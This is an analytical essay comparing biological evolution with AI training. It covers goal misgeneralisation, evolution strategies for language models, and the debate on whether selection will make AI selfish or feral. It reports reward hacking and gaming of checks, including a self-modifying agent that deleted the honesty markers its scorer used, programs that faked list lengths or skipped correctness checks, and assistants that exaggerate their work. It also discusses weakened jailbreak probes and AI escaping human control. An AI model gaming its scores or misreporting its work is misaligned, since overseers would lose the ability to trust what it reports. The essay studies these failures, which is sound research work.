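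It can also be hard to tell whether a particular desire helps or harms reproduction. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* disputes the book's example of sucralose, an artificial sweetener. Eating a lot of sugar can make people obese, which is bad for fertility, so a sweetener without the calories may bring them closer to what selection favoured.

### Whether selection has a target

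In his 2023 post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala questions whether evolution ever gave humans a target to miss. He argues that selection favoured particular traits, such as a liking for sweet food, and that people still have them. He concludes that if the analogy with evolution holds, AI systems should be more likely to do what training selected them for.

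He also disputes the claim that sex reliably led to children until contraception recently broke the link. Cannell makes the related point that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old.

Work in the philosophy of biology supports part of Sotala's case. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. That would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

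Reward plays a similar role in reinforcement learning, since it determines how strongly training reinforces a behaviour. A system trained this way may keep the habits that earned it reward without wanting reward itself. Byrnes's reply to Sotala applies here too, because old habits can have new effects. He accepts that people still have the old drives, but says that their lives have changed so much that Ev would be astonished anyway.

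A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* raises the more practical objection that engineers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get networks that do them. That record deserves weight, but much of it comes from conditions similar to training, where an agent that seeks red objects would also look perfect.

### What digital evolution adds

Human evolution happened once, and researchers can't rerun it with different food. They can repeat digital evolution as often as they like, as Lenski and colleagues did when they counted how many Avida populations evolved EQU. In an evolutionary algorithm, they also know exactly what the score measures because they wrote it, so they avoid the dispute over which measure to use for humans. The same dispute arises in digital worlds like Tierra, where nobody wrote a score.

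The main limitation is that most digital organisms are too simple to have goals. Tierra's 27-instruction cheats, for example, don't search through plans. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune's experiment with poisonous food came closer to the human case, because its networks evolved to learn during their lifetimes. It therefore had both of the levels Pope describes, evolution and learning within a lifetime.

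Those networks also scored well on a reasonable measure for the wrong reason, and would have done no better than chance if food and poison had come in random order. The maze agent's failure is more worrying because the agent remains skilful and uses its skill to reach something other than the intended goal.

To test the human argument properly, researchers would have to evolve agents that can plan and learn, then change the agents' world and see what they pursue. Repeating this many times would show how often the agents pursue something other than the score. If Pope is right, researchers would learn more about human evolution than about gradient descent, because in both the experiment and human evolution an outer process designs learners. Experimenting on gradient-trained agents is a more direct way to study current AI.

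### Goal misgeneralisation in trained agents

Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in 2022 with agents trained by reinforcement learning. They demonstrated goal misgeneralisation, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains as a failure that appears in circumstances unlike those in training. The agent is still competent, but it uses its skills to pursue the wrong objective. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes three of their experiments:

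| Environment | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a game with obstacles | The coin was always at the right-hand end | The coin was in a random place | It got past the obstacles, ignored the coin and went to the end |
| Maze | The cheese was always in the upper right corner | The cheese was elsewhere | It navigated competently to the wrong place |
| Keys and chests | There were twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | It collected all the keys, although it could use only half |

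The reward was correct in all three cases. In training, getting the coin earned the same reward as running to the end. Keys were scarce during training, so an agent that collected every key it saw would have done well. The second failure therefore doesn't depend on anything unique to biological evolution.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that Langosco and colleagues distinguished goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation. An agent that blunders into walls in a new maze has lost its skill, while one that goes efficiently to an empty corner still has its skill but pursues the wrong goal. Both will score badly, so researchers have to check which failure has occurred.

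*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured how well agents pursued the suspected proxy, which training had never rewarded. In its version of keys and chests, a simulated mouse could reach at most three chests in the relevant levels, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was prioritizing keys too highly. The results suggested that the agents were still capable and were pursuing the proxy.

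Minimax regret, the remedy in that paper's title, means minimising the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible result, rather than improving its average. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one CoinRun level out of 1,000. An agent that ignores the coin loses only about 0.1% of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But the agent loses all the reward on that one level, and minimax regret would focus training on that loss. The method still needs some levels where the coin is not at the end.

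These experiments don't show that the agents had goals in the strict sense used by Hubinger and colleagues, which is an objective the system uses in an internal search, rather than one its behaviour appears to serve. The CoinRun agent might just have a habit of moving right. The experiments are therefore good evidence for step 4 as a claim about behaviour, but much weaker evidence for it as a claim about what happens inside the network.

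### A test on language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which researchers trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every label was right, but the models learned to choose answers by their position. Their behaviour also shifted on data unlike anything in the training set.

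The paper compares this to a 2023 experiment in which researchers did not change the model's weights but reordered the examples in its prompt so that the answer was always A. The model justified A in its reasoning without mentioning the pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. Such influences can be hard to spot from a model's answers. Young (2026), whose results the paper also cites, gave reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer.

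Training can have effects beyond the task even when nothing in the data looks wrong. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that further training on harmless data can weaken a language model's safety training.

The always-A experiment also shows that the two failures can be hard to separate. The paper has "reward hacking" in its title but classes the result as goal misgeneralisation in its text. If the score means agreement with the correct label, the score was right and the models learned the wrong rule. But if it means agreement on that set of questions, the score was wrong, because it gave full marks for choosing A every time.

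The repair that worked for the poisonous food also works here, under either description. If the researchers shuffled the answers, always choosing A would score only about 25% on questions with four options. But people can remove only the patterns they know about, and ordinary training data may contain many that nobody has noticed.

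## Experiments that apply evolutionary search to language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied evolutionary search to language models in two ways. Some evolve the model's weights instead of training them by reinforcement learning. Others leave the weights fixed and have the model write the mutations for a population of programs, as Kumar and colleagues did with Core War. These experiments are the most direct evidence on claim (a), that people may build advanced AI by evolutionary search. In some of them, researchers also train the same model by reinforcement learning, which helps test claim (b), that gradient training behaves like evolution.

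### Evolving a model's weights

Most researchers assumed that random perturbation would not work on language models because they have billions of weights. Earlier work with evolution strategies had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) evolved models of up to 8 billion weights with a population of 30.

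They used the evolution-strategies update described earlier, scoring each of the 30 altered models on the training questions. Their program rescales the scores to average zero, so the weights move away from perturbations that scored below average. Storing 30 sets of noise for billions of weights would take too much memory, so the program keeps only the random seed that generated each set. It can then recreate the noise one layer at a time, add it to the model, and subtract it after the test. The altered models always pick their most probable next word, so any difference in score comes from the weights.

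The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number using arithmetic on a few given numbers. With 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

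Evolution strategies did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models, with the same number of training evaluations. They raised the accuracy of one 3-billion-weight model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO run reached 32.5%. On the smallest model, which started at 0.1%, they reached 14.4%, and neither reinforcement learning method got above 0.5%. Qiu and colleagues explain this last result by saying that a weak model almost never produces a correct answer for reinforcement learning to reinforce, whereas evolution strategies vary the weights and may create a version that does.

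### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model to give shorter answers, using a reward that was easy to hack. For each question they wrote down the shortest correct answer, and the reward depended only on length:

$$R = -\left|\,\text{length of the model's answer} - \text{length of the shortest correct answer}\,\right|.$$

One of the two training questions was "3 + 5 =", for which the shortest correct answer is "8". The answer "The answer is 8." has 16 characters, so it scores −15. Both "8" and the incorrect answer "#" score 0, the maximum.

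Models trained with GRPO sometimes hacked this reward by producing short strings of nonsensical symbols. They did so when the penalty on KL divergence from the original model was absent or very weak, but not when it was stronger. Models trained with evolution strategies had no such penalty, yet they scored about as well and never hacked the reward this way.

Qiu and colleagues give two possible reasons. The first is that GRPO explores by choosing words at random, so over a long answer it has many chances to find a nonsense symbol that scores well. The second is that evolution strategies optimise the average score of many perturbed models, so they should be less likely to keep a hack that works only at very precise settings of the weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also describes the objective as the expected reward over a perturbed population.

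Qiu and colleagues haven't shown that the hacks are fragile to noise in the weights, although the objective isn't in dispute. Someone could test this by adding the same noise to a model that GRPO had trained to answer in symbols and checking whether its reward collapses. A behavior as simple as answering with one symbol might well survive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have direct evidence for their broader explanation that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward.

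The experiment was small, with one model, two training questions, eight test questions and four runs at each setting, and the paper doesn't report how many of the GRPO runs hacked the reward. The abstract of the version presented at the 2026 ICML conference, *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, still lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the method's advantages, although this is a reasonable hypothesis supported by one experiment.

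### Replications and forgetting

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the Countdown comparison on two of the same models and got a different winner.

| Model | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
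| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 37.3% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.5% | 16.8% | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies did about equally well in both papers, but GRPO did far better in Abdi and colleagues' paper than in Qiu and colleagues'. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Abdi and colleagues report the best accuracy reached at any point in training. Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model but tried only four combinations of settings, so much of the large lead they found for evolution strategies probably came from weak reinforcement learning runs. In Abdi and colleagues' tests, across four tasks and both models, GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by a few points.

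Other results are more favourable to evolution. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four of their tasks when run for 300 rounds. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that models trained this way have broader reasoning coverage, which roughly means they can solve more problems when given many attempts at each. The original team's lab now makes a more modest claim about mathematics, and Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026) describes the method as performing "competitively" with reinforcement learning. Overall, the two approaches seem to reach similar accuracy.

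However, GRPO and evolution strategies change the model in very different ways. Hoy and colleagues measured how far each method moved the weights during training on one task. The distance was 1.00 for GRPO and 87.28 for evolution strategies.

Nearly all of the extra distance is random. Suppose a weight has no effect on the score. Its perturbations are then unrelated to which versions scored well, but the algorithm still adds them up and moves the weight slightly in a random direction. These steps accumulate over the rounds, so the squared distance for the whole model grows as

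$$\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $d$ is the number of weights, $T$ is the number of rounds and $N$ is the population. Hoy and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.00075$, 100 rounds per task, a population of 30 and a model with about 4 billion weights. The formula gives a squared distance of about 7,500, or a distance of 87, which is almost exactly what they measured. After four tasks and 400 rounds, it gives 173, and they measured 173.00.

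This drift can damage abilities that the score doesn't measure. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn. With evolution strategies, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. With GRPO, it ended at 78.3%. However, the evolved model improved slightly at following instructions, while the GRPO model got slightly worse.

Abdi and colleagues found that their model reached nearly its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 rounds, but its accuracy on an older task kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best. The formula explains why, since the random steps don't stop when the score levels off. It also suggests stopping early or using a larger population to limit the decline. Quadrupling the population would halve the random distance, but each round would need four times as much computation.

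This unintended change differs from reward hacking and correlated responses because selection plays no part in it. The nearest biological comparison is genetic drift, in which traits that don't affect survival change by chance. It also weakens a reassuring result from the conciseness experiment, where Qiu and colleagues took low KL divergence on their test questions as a sign that the model had kept its abilities. A model can stay close to the original on one set of questions while moving far from it on another. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics with evolution strategies shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats (a unit of KL divergence), while GRPO shifted them by 0.01.

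For claim (b), the resemblance is therefore close on what the score measures but poor elsewhere. When Hoy and colleagues blended the two sets of trained weights, accuracy didn't collapse at any proportion, so the solutions are not in completely separate regions of weight space. But two methods that look equivalent on the training task can still produce models that differ in untested behaviour, which is usually what worries safety researchers. Both replications measured accuracy and forgetting, so neither shows whether evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking.

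### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system for LLM-driven program evolution is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A user gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some high-scoring programs from those it has stored.
2. It shows them to a language model, which writes a change.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it with the evaluation function.
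4. It stores the program with its score, so that the program can become a parent later.

GenProg used a similar loop, but its mutations didn't depend on what the code meant. A language model can make a coherent change across many lines, which makes the search much more powerful and also lets it find more sophisticated exploits.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians published several papers based on the results, but they often encountered reward hacking. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The study doesn't report how many experiments were affected.

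One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of "length". Python lets a programmer define a new kind of object and choose what number it returns as its length. If an evaluation function counts the points in a construction by checking the length of a list, a program could return a list of three points whose reported length is a million. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, but this exploit doesn't require that, because the program supplies the object that the function measures.

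The researchers tried to catch such problems with a critique agent, a language model that examines the setup before a run starts. Its instructions list reward hacks that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. Bäuerle and colleagues say it was effective at identifying common hacks, but others still appeared during the runs. The mathematicians dealt with these by trial and error, typically starting with short runs, watching what happened, repairing the score and starting again before committing to a run of several days.

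Repairing the score can also make it less exact. One participant wanted to solve a problem with as few hyperplanes (flat slices through a high-dimensional space) as possible. The score was a whole number, so it didn't distinguish near misses from other failures. The participant and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving near misses partial credit, with a heavy penalty for each case missed. This would reward partial progress, much as the intermediate rewards did for EQU in Avida. But the participant warned that in this kind of problem, "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case", so partial credit could raise the score without bringing the search any closer to a real solution.

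### AlphaEvolve in safety research

Google DeepMind researchers have had similar trouble when using AlphaEvolve for AI safety work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used it to look for better probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible one.

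Some of the apparent progress was luck. A probe's performance depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, and AlphaEvolve kept designs that happened to get good ones, which is an example of regressional Goodhart. The researchers think this explains a large early improvement in the score. They reduced the problem by training each design several times with different random numbers.

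The evolved probes were also worse at detecting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The researchers had excluded jailbreaks from the score that AlphaEvolve optimised. An ordinary probe of the kind AlphaEvolve started from missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, while an evolved probe from early in the run missed 42.3% and one from the end missed 11.3%. Both evolved probes nevertheless had lower overall test error than the ordinary one. Neither the optimised score nor the overall test result would have revealed this regression.

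The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks for testing their defences, which led to reward hacking. Some of the evolved jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The scoring code counted a missing response as a successful attack, so these jailbreaks scored highly. Kramár and colleagues mitigated the problem by counting missing responses as failures. They say surprising failures like this were common. The exploit resembles that of the tic-tac-toe networks that won by making their opponents run out of memory.

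### Agents that change their own code

AlphaEvolve keeps the evaluation function out of reach of the programs it evolves. That separation is harder to maintain when an agent can edit its own code. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes such a coding agent from 2025. The system keeps an archive of agents, has one propose a change to its own code, and tests the changed version on programming tasks. The language model inside the agent stays the same, but the agent can give it new tools or a different workflow.

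In one experiment, the developers used the system to reduce false claims by an agent that it had run tests on code. Special markers in the agent's output helped the scoring code detect these claims. According to The Decoder, the system developed some genuine countermeasures, but in other cases it removed the markers, so the false claims no longer counted against the agent and its score rose without it becoming more honest. GenProg similarly removed evidence that its scoring code relied on when it deleted its answer files.

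The Decoder writes that the system removed the markers "deliberately". The result alone doesn't show this, because a search that keeps high-scoring changes would keep this one whatever the reason for it. Random mutations have no intent behind them, but a language model might have intended the exploit. Finding out would require looking at the model's reasoning when it wrote the change.

Sakana AI also released the AI CUDA Engineer in 2025, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. Its reported speed-ups came partly from programs that exploited a flaw in how the test code handled memory, which let them avoid the check that their answers were correct. A program can easily become faster by skipping work, so a speed score is reliable only if the correctness check is too. This exploit reached the published results, unlike most of those in Lehman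 and colleagues' collection, which the experimenters caught themselves.

### Evolution compared with independent sampling

A language model can also write programs without evolution, so evolution may not be the cause of these failures. In independent sampling, researchers give the model the same task description thousands of times and keep the best program. No program has a parent, so improvements can't accumulate over generations.

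Researchers usually compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by letting each generate the same number of candidate programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that this favours evolution. Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost of running it. An evolutionary prompt includes the current program and others from the archive, so an evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in their experiments, compared with about 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample.

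One study tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks using the language model GPT-5 mini, with 40 runs of each combination. Given the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. It won by 23 to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. The goal in that problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

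This is good evidence that evolution's advantage is often smaller than it looks, but its size depends on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat independent sampling by 30% on average, and by more than 50% on one task. The comparison with GPT-5 mini also covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, because the researchers ran out of independent samples to match the rest. Sampling had almost stopped improving by then, but evolution was still getting better.

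### How often the winning programs were exploits

Oved and colleagues also checked whether the best program from each run had actually done its task. They included runs that seemed to go well, so this is close to the audit the older anecdotes lacked.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, scheduling requests to a language model | Answering only 2% of the requests | 22 of 120 |
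| Transaction scheduling | Scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast, planning data transfers | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

At most 29 of the 593 audited runs, or about 5%, ended in an exploit. Five tasks are too few to establish a rate for the whole field, but they do show that reward hacking can be fairly common on one task and absent on another, even with the same language model and search methods.

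A rare exploit can dominate a result. Three of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs ended in an exploit, but one of the exploiting programs scored about five times as high as the best programs from independent sampling. After the researchers removed the exploits, the evolutionary method that had produced this program had a 2% advantage over independent sampling. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in such an exploit, and the exploit outscores every program without one, the best of 40 runs will be an exploit about 64% of the time. Researchers who report only their best result are therefore much more likely to publish an exploit than the rate per run suggests.

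### Whether selection, the model or the score is responsible

The strongest evidence suggests that the exploits came from the scoring. Circle packing and the Heilbronn problem were the only two tasks whose scorers properly checked the programs' output, and the only two without exploits. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But it fits the other cases, such as the jailbreaks that crashed the server, where changing how missing responses were scored reduced the problem.

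Selection over generations doesn't seem necessary for finding exploits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares several ways of getting language models to find loopholes in regulations. One set of regulations is historical, and the researchers planted loopholes in the other two. The figures below are recall, the percentage of loopholes each method found.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
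|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Evolved prompts | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Evolution clearly outperformed independent sampling on only one of the three sets, and reinforcement learning did best on only one. A model that already contains a lot of information about loopholes can find many of them without building on partial solutions from earlier attempts.

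Selection still affects what happens after an exploit appears. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Each copy became a possible parent, so much of the run went to producing variations of a program that didn't work. Independent sampling avoids this waste, but someone still picks the highest-scoring program at the end. They will pick an exploit if even one of 8,000 samples contains an exploit that outscores the rest.

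The language model's contribution is harder to isolate. GenProg returned empty lists and deleted files without a language model, so reward hacking doesn't require one. But random mutation would be unlikely to assemble the several coordinated pieces of code needed to redefine the length of a list. The model's instructions also matter. Late in the search for better probes, AlphaEvolve's best programs contained odd comments about "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues think the likely cause was one of their own prompts, which told the model to suggest a crazy idea.

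It is also unclear whether different models hack at different rates. The researchers found no exploits among the 118 winning transaction-scheduling programs they checked from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three among the 120 from GPT-5 mini. If the two models were equally prone to the exploit, all three cases would still come from GPT-5 mini about one time in eight.

A better experiment would run the same task, with the same flawed scorer, three ways: random mutations with selection, independent samples from a language model, and a language model with selection. Counting the exploits in each would separate the effect of the model from that of inheritance. Oved and colleagues came closest, but they report exploit counts only for the evolutionary runs and didn't include random mutation.

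These experiments also don't measure whether exploits become more or less common as searches get longer. A longer search has more chances to find a rare exploit, but the transaction-scheduling exploit appeared early and at little expense, so short trial runs may catch some of the worst problems.

The methods also differ in where the exploit ends up. Program evolution doesn't change the language model, so deleting the bad program removes the exploit, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, a model trained only on the historical regulations also became better at finding loopholes in the other two sets. At its best point in training, it beat models trained directly on those sets by more than 15 percentage points. Closing the loopholes in the historical regulations would not remove that ability.

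## Selection among AI systems that are copied and replaced

In the AlphaEvolve experiments, a search algorithm selected which programs to copy, but in ordinary commercial use people choose which AI systems to copy. A company tries several AI agents (language models with instructions and tools for acting on someone's behalf), keeps the ones that seem to work, copies their instructions for new tasks and drops the rest. Claim (c) is that these choices amount to selection, whatever method trained the models. The main critics accept that this is some kind of selection, but they dispute whether it favours harmful traits and whether people have lost control of it or soon will.

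### The case that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may come to dominate AI development because competition between companies and between countries weakens people's safety measures.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps something spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, a parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't know that it is doing this. Hendrycks adds that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly in this sense. This definition is so broad that it also covers spreadsheets, which took over people's work and spread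 as a result. Evidence that selection favours selfish AI in this sense is therefore not yet evidence that it favours AI that resists control.

Hendrycks argues that selection can favor less scrupulous agents because they have more options. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents can do everything the others can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. If this earns them only 2% more copies per round of replacement, and the two types start equally common, the rival's type will make up about 88% of the population after 100 rounds. The advantage disappears if penalties exceed the extra profit, so the argument depends on how well people enforce the law.

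Hendrycks expects other traits to help an AI spread. A useful AI will attract users, but so will one that only appears useful. An AI that is deeply embedded in a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to keep running. An AI that gains influence and resources can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it.

He cites history as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning then replaced such systems because it performed better, although its decisions are much harder to understand. This is a fair example of developers giving up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence about selfishness, because deep learning systems didn't replace older ones by resisting or deceiving their developers.

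### Separating selection from redesign

Hendrycks supports the extension of Darwin's theory beyond biology with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is a parent's value for the trait, $w$ is the number of successors it leaves, and $\Delta z$ is the average difference between those successors and the parent. The first term is the effect of selection and is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers changes during copying.

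For example, suppose four agents answer 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of questions correctly, and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 successors respectively. Their average accuracy is 50%. If the copies are exact, the next generation averages 65%, so selection has added 15 percentage points. If the person making the copies also improves each one by 5 points, the average is 70%, and the extra 5 points are counted in the second term.

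The equation holds for any population in which each successor has a known parent. It therefore applies to AI systems, but it doesn't show that they will become selfish. That depends on whether selfish systems leave more successors, and on what changes when people build those successors.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects AI evolution to differ radically from biological evolution because AI systems will deliberately design their descendants, whereas DNA mutations are random. This makes the second term of the Price equation, which measures how traits change between parent and offspring, much more important. A developer who removes a harmful trait from every new version can offset market selection for it, but an AI that designs its own successors might strengthen the trait.

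### Evolvable AI and partial control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes and answers many of the paper's arguments. He says that Müller and his co-authors argue that AI is getting dangerously close to evolving without human control, but don't claim that it already does.

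Some researchers think the important threshold is when AI systems become complex enough to evolve further complexity. AI systems might reach it long before they match human intelligence, since even bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence.

Müller and his co-authors also use antibiotics to illustrate how attempts to control evolving AI could go wrong. A drug that kills most of the bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. They argue that any control on evolving AI that is less than fully effective will similarly select for the ability to get around it. Ofria's screening of digital organisms was a small example of this. So, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI reproduction to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

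The antibiotic comparison applies only if the systems that escape control go on to reproduce. Suppose a filter misses one in ten harmful answers from a chatbot. The missed answers don't reproduce, so selection doesn't make the filter less effective. It would if people kept copying whichever chatbots got past the filter, or if the chatbots could copy themselves. The comparison is a good reason to prevent self-copying AI from spreading, but not a reason to think that every imperfect safeguard will select for systems that evade it.

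### Domesticated or feral

Boudry's main reply, which builds on Boudry and Friederich's comparison, is that AI is still domesticated. In Human Progress, he defines domestication by who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them mate, and feral if they escape and regain their autonomy. PNAS published a short version of the reply in 2026, and Quillette published a longer one, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, the same year.

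Müller and his co-authors offer the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that modify their own code, as an example of AI development moving towards ecosystem selection. Boudry argues that it is still breeder selection, because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. He is right, but the system also removed the markers that its scoring code relied on, which shows that people can choose the criterion and still get a result they didn't want.

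Boudry also rejects the warning by Müller and his co-authors that selecting AI for cognitive capacity could weaken human control. He points out that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it provides little evidence about agents that can run code, spend money or use other computers.

Boudry also disagrees with Müller and his co-authors about what happens when many people can copy and modify a model. Müller's group thinks this is more like ecology than breeding, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry compares it to medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred without any central programme. He thinks having many breeders with different tastes should make it less likely that one selfish type takes over.

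This reassurance depends on the breeders wanting different things. Dog breeders did, which is why there are both greyhounds and dachshunds. But companies that use AI agents share some pressures, such as the cost of running them, and these can push many separate populations of agents in the same direction.

Müller and his co-authors add that even if developers select for docility, online platforms may select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry accepts that this could do real harm but calls it breeding by people with bad intentions, much like the design of addictive cigarettes. The distinction matters because a government can fine human breeders or order them to stop, but it has no breeder to act against when programs copy themselves.

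### Deception, precaution and what happens after an escape

Boudry thinks most apparent deception by language models comes from their training on human writing. A model given a role in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story, much as it will declare its love when given a role in a romance. He would accept an evolutionary explanation only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations because of their deception and passed the trait on.

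Müller and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter whether the deception comes from evolution or training, because either way an AI that deceives people gains leverage over them. It could use this leverage to gain further capabilities, including the ability to make copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences. Uncontrolled evolution could then begin, even if the deception itself came from training.

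In a later response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry claims that how well a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future propagation. This seems too strong. If a company keeps an assistant that exaggerates how much work it has done and drops one that reports honestly, exaggeration has helped the first assistant spread, even if neither assistant wants this. How often this happens and whether later versions keep the trait are empirical questions.

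There is also disagreement about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues argue that the response to the risk should be based on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

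Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides are closer on this policy than their disagreement about precaution suggests.

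They differ more on what would follow an escape. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

Boudry himself mentions an important exception to this pattern. Early humans, who were much more intelligent than their prey, drove several species of large animal to extinction. He replies that feral AI would also have to compete with tame AI working for people. That could help a great deal, but only if the tame systems are capable and reliable enough, and that can't be assumed in an argument about whether control will last.

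Most of this debate concerns whether AI will become selfish. *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, a 2026 paper by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao in *Philosophy of Science*, attributes the danger to something else. Pilgrim and colleagues cite it among the warnings about AI evolution, and their own experiment is an example of how selection can produce bad results when no agent pursues its own interests.

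### A market with twenty agents

Each run of the experiment started with 20 agents. They all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model before a question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

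Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it also paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, there were no fines, but it paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. The researchers removed agents whose balance fell below zero.

To replace a bankrupt agent, the researchers chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite the parent's system prompt "with variation", and the new agent inherited only the rewritten prompt.

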